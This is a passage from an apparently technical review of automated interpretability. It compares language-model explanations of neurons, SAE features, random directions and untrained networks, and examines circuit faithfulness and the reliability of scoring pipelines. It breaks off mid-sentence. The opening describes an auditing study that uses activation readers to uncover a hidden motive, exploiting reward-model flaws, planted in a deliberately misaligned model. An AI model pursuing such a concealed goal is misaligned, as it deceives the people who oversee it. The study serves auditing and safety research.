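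According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. An ordinary prompt to the same agent therefore does not explain the result. The NLA also helped agents that could search all of the training data and mostly looked in the data from the later stages of training. It gave no benefit when agents could search only the pretraining data, because a search for "reward model" found the invented paper almost at once.

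Some design choices helped the NLA. The researchers trained it on a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model flaws, and explanations from a later-layer NLA did not mention the motive. They also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the earlier rules had given it too little weight.

More importantly, the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights already contained information about the invented paper. As in Li and colleagues' reversed test, it could have been drawing on those weights instead of reading the activations. This matters little to an auditor who only wants to find the motive, but it weakens the result as evidence that NLAs read activations faithfully. Giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help to identify the source. If it still mentioned the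 paper, the information would have come from the verbalizer's weights.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested activation readers on behaviour that nobody had planted. Three of the four authors had also worked on NLAs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for the numbers returned by a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

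They turned thousands of such experiments into a prediction task. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated how likely the change was to affect the behaviour. The baseline was Opus with the conversation alone. In the other conditions, it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE with automated feature descriptions.

None of the three tools helped the predictor make better predictions for either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night searching for better prompts and settings for each tool. The tools changed some predictions, but they misled the predictor about as often as they helped. NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but stated a causal link between them for only 0.6% of the changes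 that had an effect.

The location of the missing information may explain why this result differs from the auditing result. A secret that researchers have trained into a model can appear in a description as a word that is nowhere in the conversation, so it stands out. In the prediction task, the causes were in the prompt, which the baseline could already read. The predictors were also far more capable than the two subject models, so the tools might help more when the subject is as capable as the predictor.

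The same researchers applied a plain-prompt baseline to the four case studies published with NLAs. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, and NLA descriptions led Anthropic to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. Given only a description of the behaviour, Opus could guess the cause in all four cases. The people who described the behaviours already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. An investigator would also still have to decide which guess to check first, and an NLA could help with that even if it never suggested a cause Opus had missed.

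## SAE features against neurons, random directions and untrained networks

Agents and activation readers change the explainer or its evidence, but researchers can also keep the explainer and the test the same and change the unit being explained. If one pipeline scores SAE features higher than neurons, the features are easier to describe. But SAE features could also score highly for reasons unrelated to what the subject model has learned, so the comparison needs random directions and untrained networks as well as neurons.

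### Features against other directions in a small model

In 2023, soon after OpenAI released its method, researchers applied it to Pythia-70M, a small language model from EleutherAI. They compared SAE features with neurons, random directions, and directions from two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, and ICA finds directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible.

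The researchers followed OpenAI's procedure, but with GPT-3.5 as the simulator, and scored between 40 and 150 units of each kind on a combination of top-activating and random text fragments. In the feed-forward layer they tested, SAE features outscored neurons and random directions, while PCA and ICA did no better than neurons. The sample favoured PCA because it included only the first components, and only about the first 30 of 2,048 were easy to explain.

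However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, neurons give a less complete and less interpretable account of the network than principal components do.

An SAE feature differs from a random direction in more than its direction. Its activation is

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where $e_i$ is the direction the feature reads and $b_i$ is a constant, the bias, that the SAE learns. The bias is nearly always negative, so the feature stays silent unless the match is strong. This removes a lot of noise, and a random direction might score just as well after the same cleaning.

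The researchers tested this with three extra baselines. They removed the bias from the SAE features, and they added a negative bias of proportionate size to the neurons and to the random directions. Features without the bias still clearly outscored both neurons and random directions, which improved slightly at most when given a bias. The features' lead on the combined test therefore came mainly from their directions. But on random fragments alone, features without the bias were almost useless for predicting activations.

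A cut-off can also lower a score. The test's random fragments came only from those with some activation, so a stricter cut-off left fragments that were harder to tell apart from the top ones. Adding the bias therefore changed the test text as well as the unit.

In the residual stream, the features scored no higher on average than individual coordinates on the combined test, although they beat every baseline on the top fragments alone and on the random fragments alone. This can happen because the correlation pools all the tokens. Some coordinates stay high throughout a fragment, such as one full of numbers. The explanation "numeric values, sequences, and lists" then identifies the active fragments without explaining any of the variation inside them.

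Suppose that a coordinate alternates between 6 and 10 in the top fragments and between 0 and 2 in the random ones. A simulator predicts 8 for every token of a top fragment and 1 for every token of a random one. The variance between the two kinds of fragment is 12.25 and the average variance within them is 2.5, so the correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{12.25}{12.25 + 2.5}} = 0.91$$

The simulator gets this score without predicting any rise or fall in activation within a fragment. Units that stay active over long stretches of text will score higher on this test than units that respond to single words, even if their explanations are much vaguer.

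### Neurons reduced to their strongest activations

Paulo and colleagues made the comparison on larger models, with a test that also covers weak activations. For each unit, they used 100 passages that did not activate it and 100 that did, ten from each tenth of its activation range. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored the explanations.

A yes-or-no test needs a cut-off for neurons, because Llama's neurons are non-zero on nearly every token. Paulo and colleagues counted a neuron as active only if it was among the 32 most active on a token, or among the 256 most active in a looser version. For a random-direction baseline, they built an untrained SAE with 131,072 random directions and counted the 50 highest on each token as active, which is close to the average number active in Gemma's SAEs. The table shows median scores.

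| Unit | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons, top 32 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons, top 256 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual SAE with 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, feed-forward SAE with 262,000 features | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons, top 32 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
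| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons, top 256 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Untrained SAE (random directions) | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |

SAE features beat neurons by a wide margin in both models. Neurons do slightly better than random directions in Gemma but no better in Llama, although the Llama comparison is rough because the untrained SAE was built to match Gemma's.

Even with the cut-off, neurons fire more often than features. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, so with 32 active per token, the average neuron fires on 0.22% of tokens. With fewer than 60 of 262,000 features active, the average feature fires on at most 0.023%. To match that rate, Paulo and colleagues would have had to keep only about three neurons per token. Gemma's neurons scored higher with the tighter of the two cut-offs, so an even tighter one might have narrowed the gap.

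Firing rarely isn't enough to make a unit easy to explain, though. The random directions fired about as rarely as Gemma's features but scored 0.55 on fuzzing, while the features scored 0.76. Most of the features' lead must therefore come from which directions the SAE learned.

Random directions also do badly when the test is about a unit's effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues adjusted each intervention until it changed the model's predictions by the same amount, because a strong enough intervention makes any direction's effect easy to describe. The effects of SAE features were still easier to describe than those of random directions, and the difference grew with stronger interventions.

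### SAEs trained on untrained networks

The untrained SAE was applied to a trained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the reverse and trained SAEs on models that had learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the normal trained model
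- the model as it was before any training
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained matrix
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept
- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word never has the same vector twice

Each SAE had 64 times as many features as its input had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations, mostly by fuzzing.

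In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. The pattern held when Heap and colleagues trained some SAEs on ten times as much text, and when they varied SAE size and sparsity on one model.

Random layers can produce explainable features because they still turn the same word into similar vectors. An SAE can find a direction for that word, and the explainer only has to name the word. In the model before training, one feature fires on "trainers" and another on "papers". In a version with random weights, a feature fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". A token lookup table would describe these features as well as a sentence does. The scores fall in the noise control, which removes the link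 between words and vectors.

Heap and colleagues measured how closely each feature is tied to particular tokens by computing an entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t* in its top passages. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models but generally stayed lower in random versions. Only trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. Reporting only an SAE's average score hides this difference.

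Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which random networks did much worse than trained ones. In one, explanation scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers, which fits their own results for small models. In the other, SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because many of its meaningful units are single, rare words, which a network can keep apart without training. A useful concept in chess, such as a fork, need not be rare, and a network can't recognise a fork without training.

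These results undermine the claim that a high average score shows that an SAE has found what the model learned. They don't affect the comparison with neurons, which concerns two sets of units in the same trained model. They also don't make the explanations false, since a feature that fires on "papers" will still do so in new text. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture more in trained models than in random ones without the average scores showing it.

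Together with the untrained SAE result in Paulo and colleagues' study, these results suggest that training the SAE affects the score more than training the subject model does, at least for the larger Pythia models. Untrained SAE directions score close to chance even in a trained model, while a trained SAE can score well even on a random one. Scores are also a poor measure of how much of the model an SAE captures. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with very few features reconstructed the activations much less accurately than larger ones, but their explanation scores were similar.

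*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares findings of this kind to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which ran many tests without correcting for their number, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

The salmon analogy only partly fits SAEs. The salmon's responses were noise and would not have recurred in a second scan, but a feature for "papers" is a real regularity, so correcting for the number of tests would not remove it. Méloux and colleagues' broader proposal, to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives, fits better. Here the alternative is that any network that represents different words differently would contain the same feature. Researchers could test this without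 training a second SAE by scoring a token lookup table on every feature and counting how many explanations beat it.

### Which numbers count as neurons

Neurons may also have looked worse than they are because some studies measured the wrong units. Much of the evidence against neurons comes from circuit tracing, which looks for a small set of units that accounts for a particular behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier circuit studies had taken their "neurons" from the output of the feed-forward network, after its second matrix.

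Each coordinate of that matrix's output is a weighted sum of every neuron in the layer. The network applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, which favors using single neurons for single purposes. This pressure doesn't apply to the output coordinates.

Arora and colleagues compared the two on a grammar task in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Let *m* be the difference between the scores the model gives to the right and wrong verbs. To test a circuit *C*, they kept its units as they were, set all the others to their mean activations, and computed

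$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *M* is the full model and ∅ is the model with every unit set to its mean. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but sets the circuit's units to their means and keeps the rest. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose that *m* is 5 for the full model and 1 with every unit set to its mean. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 1.2, the completeness is 0.05, so hardly anything important lies outside it.

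Switching from output coordinates to real neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features, so Arora and colleagues also changed how they chose the units.

The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on a contrasting sentence ("The parent") to its value on the original, and averages the gradient of *m* along the way. It takes ten backward passes through the model in their set-up and can be noisy in deep networks. The replacement, RelP, takes one gradient in a version of the model whose non-linear parts are frozen at their current values:

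$$\text{importance}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v}$$

Here $v(x)$ and $v(x')$ are the unit's activations on the original and contrasting sentences. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAEs trained on the feed-forward output.

Arora and colleagues made the comparison fairer by using both ranking methods on both kinds of unit and by testing every circuit in the original model, without the frozen parts. RelP helped the feed-forward SAEs slightly and the residual-stream SAEs not at all. The test gave the SAEs a small advantage by letting a circuit include the whole reconstruction error, the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reproduce, as a single unit.

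A small circuit may still be hard to describe. In a case study, Arora and colleagues traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 that had particularly meaningful descriptions, which Choi and colleagues had generated. The 23 fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and steering five of them changed the model's top answer.

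Changing the activation of one neuron, described as responding to "is" when the text is about state capitals, was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons because of their descriptions, so we can't tell from the case study how well descriptions fit the other 234. Neurons can therefore work as well as SAE features for building circuits and still score lower when a language model has to explain them, as they did in Paulo and colleagues' test.

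### The 2026 case for neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that modern neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had thought. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and started the OpenAI automated interpretability project that produced the GPT-2 explanations. The essay counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. By the most generous measure used in 2023, only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons were interpretable.

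The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata's main explanation for neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs is that a neuron starts with one meaning and extends to others linked to it. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A rater who knows to look for such links will find more neurons with a single job, but some of the links will be coincidences. Giving the same rater a mix of passages from two different neurons would show how often they find a coincidental link. Cammarata calls the 90% a rough number and says it varies with how far down the weak activations a rater looks.

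The essay's evidence from image models is better controlled. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Cammarata changed only the architecture, keeping the model's size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Retraining the original design still produced deep layers that were hard to interpret, so better tools can't account for the whole improvement.

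Goodfire followed the essay with a technical study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had agents run experiments on its neurons and write descriptions. A judge model then used the descriptions in three tests:

- It predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with an accuracy of 95% against random text.
- It simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values back into the model recovered 73% of the damage that could be restored after removing the neuron.
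- It wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

A description with no information about the neuron would almost never lead to record-high activations, so the writing test is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that strongly drives the neuron. It doesn't test whether they also cover the other things that strongly drive it.

The 95% is harder to interpret because random text contains few near misses. It also allows many false alarms in ordinary text. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't, the judge will raise more than 50 false alarms for every firing it correctly predicts.

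The 73% is measured against the best possible restoration, which may not undo all the damage. Suppose removing a neuron raises the model's loss by 0.010, and the best possible restoration would lower it by 0.008. Recovering 73% of that 0.008 undoes about 58% of the total increase.

Neither figure is directly comparable with the 2023 scores, because almost everything about the test changed:

| | Bills and colleagues, 2023 | Tigges and colleagues, 2026 |
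|---|---|---|
| Subject model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
| Explainer | GPT-4, from five excerpts and later revisions | Agents that run experiments |
| Measure | Correlation over tokens | Accuracy over passages, and share of restorable damage |
| Negative examples | Random excerpts, pooled with the top ones | Random text, judged separately from activating text |
| Activations | All values in the excerpts, with negative ones set to 0 | Mostly the extremes, both positive and negative |

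Each change could raise the results without neurons being any easier to explain. The last may matter most. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd, and that stronger activations are easier to describe precisely. These are reasonable grounds for concentrating on the extremes. But Paulo and colleagues drew their test passages evenly across the activation range, so the two studies could both be right about neurons despite their opposite conclusions.

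Running Goodfire's agents and tests on GPT-2 XL, and the 2023 prompt and correlation test on Qwen, would separate the effect of the subject model from that of the method. If the agents did almost as well on GPT-2 XL as on Qwen, better methods would explain most of the improvement, and the neurons could have been just as clear in 2023. If they did badly on GPT-2 XL, the newer model's neurons probably are easier to explain.

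Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline when they analyse what neurons do within circuits. The same control would help in evaluating the descriptions. An agent could describe random mixtures of neurons from the same layer, and the judge could test those descriptions on equally extreme activations. If random mixtures also reached 90% against random text, we could learn little about neurons from the 95%. Comparing SAE features fairly would also require the same agents and judge, since a better explainer may raise their scores too.

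### Criticism and tests of usefulness

The first of Goodfire's three main claims is that few neurons matter on any given token. Tigges and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

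*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In all four model families without mixture-of-experts layers, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. Nobody could read that many neuron descriptions to understand one prediction, even if every description were perfect.

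The group also points out that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% excludes the shared expert, which processes every token. With the shared expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons. A more efficient rule, which ranks all the neurons together, keeps 12%.

Using a mixture-of-experts model may also make neurons look clearer. Herbst, Wermter and Lee found in *The Expert Strikes Back* that neurons in experts respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in ordinary feed-forward layers, and that the difference grows when the router uses a smaller share of the experts. The router could cause part of this difference. If it sends an expert only text about chemistry, the expert's neurons will seem to specialise in chemistry. inneratom-ai tested this in two such models by sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost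 as selective. They had not run the test on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which word a token is. Cammarata reports roughly similar results for models with and without experts.

Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), objects in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the results depend on the text. People study a model's internals partly to predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations, but a description that works on ordinary text may fail on jailbreaks, gibberish or patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. testingthewaters also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with SAE feature descriptions and found that the descriptions did not help.

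Two posts from Anthropic's fellowship programme study neurons through their effects. One of them, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), examines both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

The words "at once" make this claim different from Cammarata's. A neuron can contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another without counting towards the 1%. Looking at a neuron's outputs can also reveal a connection that is hard to see in the text that activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". Choi and colleagues' system described this neuron based on what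 activates it, and the description doesn't mention the name.

The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests whether neurons are useful for detecting harmful text and steering a model's behaviour. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons from their descriptions, their top passages and the words they promote. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

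This is a much better result than Huang and colleagues had in 2023, when GPT-4's explanations were mostly no better than chance for choosing which GPT-2 neurons to edit. Those explanations covered only what activates a neuron, while Shone and Dunlap also used what it adds to the output. The models and tasks also differed, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the extra information. Choosing neurons for the same task from activating text alone, and then from output words alone, would show how much each contributes.

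## How much of a score comes from the pipeline's settings

Studies that score neurons or features rarely use the same text, passages and explainer. Any of these settings could change a score by more than the difference between the units. Van der Ben and colleagues measured the effect of each setting by changing it while keeping the others fixed.

### Four settings and four scores

They studied SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a larger multilingual model from Switzerland. In the default set-up, Gemini Flash read the ten passages that activated a feature most, wrote an explanation and scored it. The passages were 32 tokens long and came from the Pile, the large mixed collection of text used to train the SAEs. Each experiment aimed for about 250 features and changed one of the following:

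- the corpus: the Pile, C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub
- the random draw: five sets of ten passages, each drawn from a feature's top 100
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording: the original explanation or one of three paraphrases
- the SAE's architecture: BatchTopK (the default), Matryoshka or standard

The scores were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, introduced purity to test whether a feature's strong activations occur only on text that fits its description. A language model rates passages 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly they express the description, and the method discards the ambiguous 1s. It then ranks the remaining passages by activation and computes the average precision:

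$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

Here $p_j$ and $r_j$ are the precision and recall if we count only the *j* most strongly activating passages as firings. If two of five passages fit the description and they rank first and third, precision is 1 when recall reaches 1/2 and 2/3 when recall reaches 1, so purity is 0.83. If the same two passages rank fourth and fifth, purity is 0.325. A random order scores higher on average when more of the passages fit, so purity has no fixed chance level.

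### Measuring consistency

If a score reflects the feature, the same feature should get a similar score each time. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score across runs. With *k* runs, the simplest estimate is (*B* − *W*)/(*B* + (*k* − 1)*W*), where *B* is *k* times the variance of the features' average scores and *W* is the average variance within a feature. An invented example has three features and two draws:

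| Second draw | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar scores | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.88 |
| Same three scores, on different features | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.4 | −0.83 |
| Every score 0.4 lower | 0.3, 0.0 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.05 |

The second draw averages 0.57 in both the first and second rows, so the averages alone would not show that the ranking has reversed. In the last row the ranking is intact, but the ICC is close to zero because this version of the ICC counts a shift shared by all features as noise. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, call this version misleading when such a shift is present. They recommend also reporting a version that excludes shifts, which is 0.85 in the first and last rows.

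Van der Ben and colleagues also fitted a model that treats each score as a sum of separate effects:

$$s = \mu + \text{feature} + \text{corpus} + \text{draw} + \text{explainer} + \text{architecture}$$

They estimated the variance of each effect and asked whether the pipeline's settings, including wording, together contribute more than architecture does.

### The results

The settings contributed more than architecture to the variance in every score on both models. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and architecture for less than 7%. For detection on Apertus-8B, corpus accounted for 50% and architecture for 11%, its largest share for any score. The paper's appendix gives different figures (50% and 2% for Pythia, 46% and 15% for Apertus), but they lead to the same conclusion.

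The table shows the ICCs, with Pythia first and Apertus second. The researchers treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
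| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Detection was the steadiest score overall. Fuzzing was the least reliable, with a poor ICC whichever setting changed, even when only the wording did. The researchers conclude that fuzzing scores depend on wording rather than meaning. However, their average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above chance. If hardly any feature scores above chance, the real differences between features are small, and the ICC will be low. SAE features scored well above chance on fuzzing in the study by Paulo and colleagues, so the problem may be this version of the test.

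The top-ranked features also changed. When Gemini Flash reworded the explanations for Pythia, about one of the ten features with the best detection scores dropped out of the top ten. When the draw changed, the old and new top tens for simulation overlapped no more than two random selections would. Someone using simulation scores to choose ten features to study or steer would therefore get almost entirely different ones after another draw.

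### Individual features and averages

The variance shares are a poor guide to how well average scores compare architectures. A feature can be followed across draws but not across architectures, because it has no counterpart in another SAE. The share for draws therefore seems to include the movement of individual features, while the share for architecture reflects only the gaps between three averages. The published numbers fit this reading. For simulation on Pythia, the variance among the three architectures' averages is 0.006, and a feature's score varies across draws by about 0.12. The ratio is 0.05, close to the 0.04 given by the appendix's shares of 2% for architecture and 50% for draws. The published shares also add up to about 100% over the five settings, so they leave out the differences between features.

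Much of the movement of individual features cancels out in an average over 250 of them. To compare SAEs by their average scores, we need to know how far the averages move. This table shows the gap between the highest and lowest average:

| Score | Pythia, five draws | Pythia, three architectures | Apertus, five draws | Apertus, three architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.646 | 0.154 | 0.587 | 0.167 |
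| Detection | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.082 |
| Fuzzing | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Purity | 0.321 | 0.020 | 0.327 | 0.069 |

According to the paper, average scores stay stable while rankings change. This holds for detection and fuzzing, but average simulation and purity scores vary widely between draws. Architecture affects detection scores at least as much as the draw does, so comparing average detection scores could be informative.

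Even the gap of 0.082 on Apertus may not come from architecture. The BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.700, and the other two about 0.62. But in the explainer experiment, under what appear to be the same settings, the BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.617. One possible cause of the difference between its two averages is the choice of features. The study accepted features with as few as one activating passage, and requiring ten would have removed about half of them.

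### Why the draw matters so much

The average simulation scores for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. Two unrelated sets of features are unlikely to produce such similar patterns by chance. If the program used the same random seeds for both models, each draw would have picked passages of the same ranks in the same order. Any bias in the scorer, such as giving higher numbers to earlier texts, would then shift all the scores in a draw in the same direction on both models.

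The researchers used the version of the ICC that counts such a shift as noise. Removing the shift, using their published averages and standard deviations, raises the ICC for simulation from −0.02 to about 0.12 on Pythia and from −0.05 to about 0.04 on Apertus. Both values are still poor, and a shared shift can't explain why the top ten changed.

Small samples probably explain much of the rest. The scorer gives one number per text instead of one per token, so each correlation is calculated from few data points. With ten texts and no true relation, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.33. The standard deviation of the scores within each draw was between 0.21 and 0.35, which is about what noise alone would produce. Bills and colleagues' original test used 640 tokens per neuron, so its scores may vary less.

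For one Pythia feature, Gemini Flash gave nearly identical explanations in all five draws, describing it as algebraic equations and similar mathematics. Yet the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. The researchers conclude that the noise comes from the test passages. They could check this for all features by scoring one explanation on several sets of passages, then several explanations on one set.

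On Pythia, explanations from different draws had an average similarity of 0.89 on a standard measure of closeness in meaning, but their scores were almost unrelated. Checking that explanations are similar therefore does not show that their scores will be similar.

### When a corpus effect is real

A feature that scores well on Wikipedia and badly on code may respond to something that code rarely contains. In that case the difference comes from the feature itself, and removing the difference would make the score a worse measure.

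This concern goes back at least to Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied single coordinates of the vector that BERT, an early language model from Google, produces for a whole sentence. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated coordinate 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they were about events on particular dates, and in novels, they described people pulling things out of bags and pockets. Each text collection alone would have suggested a clear and different explanation. Across four collections, the 25 coordinates they examined averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

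Random directions showed patterns about as often as single coordinates did (in 82% and 80% of the sets of top sentences), while only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences showed them. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the way BERT groups similar sentences together. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from one group, so they have something in common even if the direction has no single meaning. The researchers recommend testing an explanation on several datasets.

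Van der Ben and colleagues found a Pythia feature with a simulation score of 0.81 on the Pile, where the explainer labeled it as descriptions of products and services, and 0.44 on Wikipedia, where the explainer labeled it as disclosures and directives. Another feature responded to diseases in ordinary text and to computer viruses in code, and scored at least 0.69 on all four corpora.

They argue that specialisation can't be the whole explanation, because scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. More distant corpora did not produce larger differences. This is good evidence of noise, but changing the corpus also changes the passages, so some of the measured corpus effect comes from which passages were drawn. Scoring the same features on two separate samples of the Pile would show how much scores disagree when the corpus stays the same.

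### Three architectures and a narrow test

The finding that architecture matters little rests on a comparison of three SAE designs at one layer of each model. For Apertus, the standard SAE had about 4,000 features active on each token, compared with about 160 for BatchTopK, so it is surprising that the scores differed so little. The scores may be insensitive to the number of active features, or noise may be hiding an effect.

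The result doesn't extend to every comparison of units. For example, it doesn't cover Paulo and colleagues' comparison of SAE features with neurons, because Van der Ben and colleagues did not test neurons. Van der Ben and colleagues also say their findings may not hold for other scorers, layers or SAEs.

They also studied reliability, which is different from validity. Low reliability limits what a score can show, but a highly reliable score can still be a poor measure of an explanation. For example, a rule that scored each feature by its number in the dictionary would have a perfect ICC without measuring explanation quality. Chen points out that a cue present under every setting adds no variance, so this kind of study can't detect it.

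### Comparing across papers and within one

A difference of 0.1 in simulation or purity between two papers is weak evidence that either method is better, since a new draw alone moved the averages by far more. The choice of passages shown to the explainer can also have a consistent effect on scores. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations scored better when the explainer saw passages from the whole range of activations instead of only the top. Bills and colleagues, whose test text included the strongest passages, had found the opposite. Changing how passages are sampled may therefore raise scores without improving the explainer.

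Comparisons within one paper are much more reliable if both methods explain the same features and are tested on the same items. An unusually hard set of passages then lowers both scores, and much of the effect cancels in the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends this for language model benchmarks, analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing results and averaging over repeated runs can reveal much smaller differences.

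The explainer experiment shows how much pairing helps. On Apertus, GPT-4o-mini's explanations had an average simulation score of 0.709 and Gemini Flash's had 0.672. The standard error of the difference is

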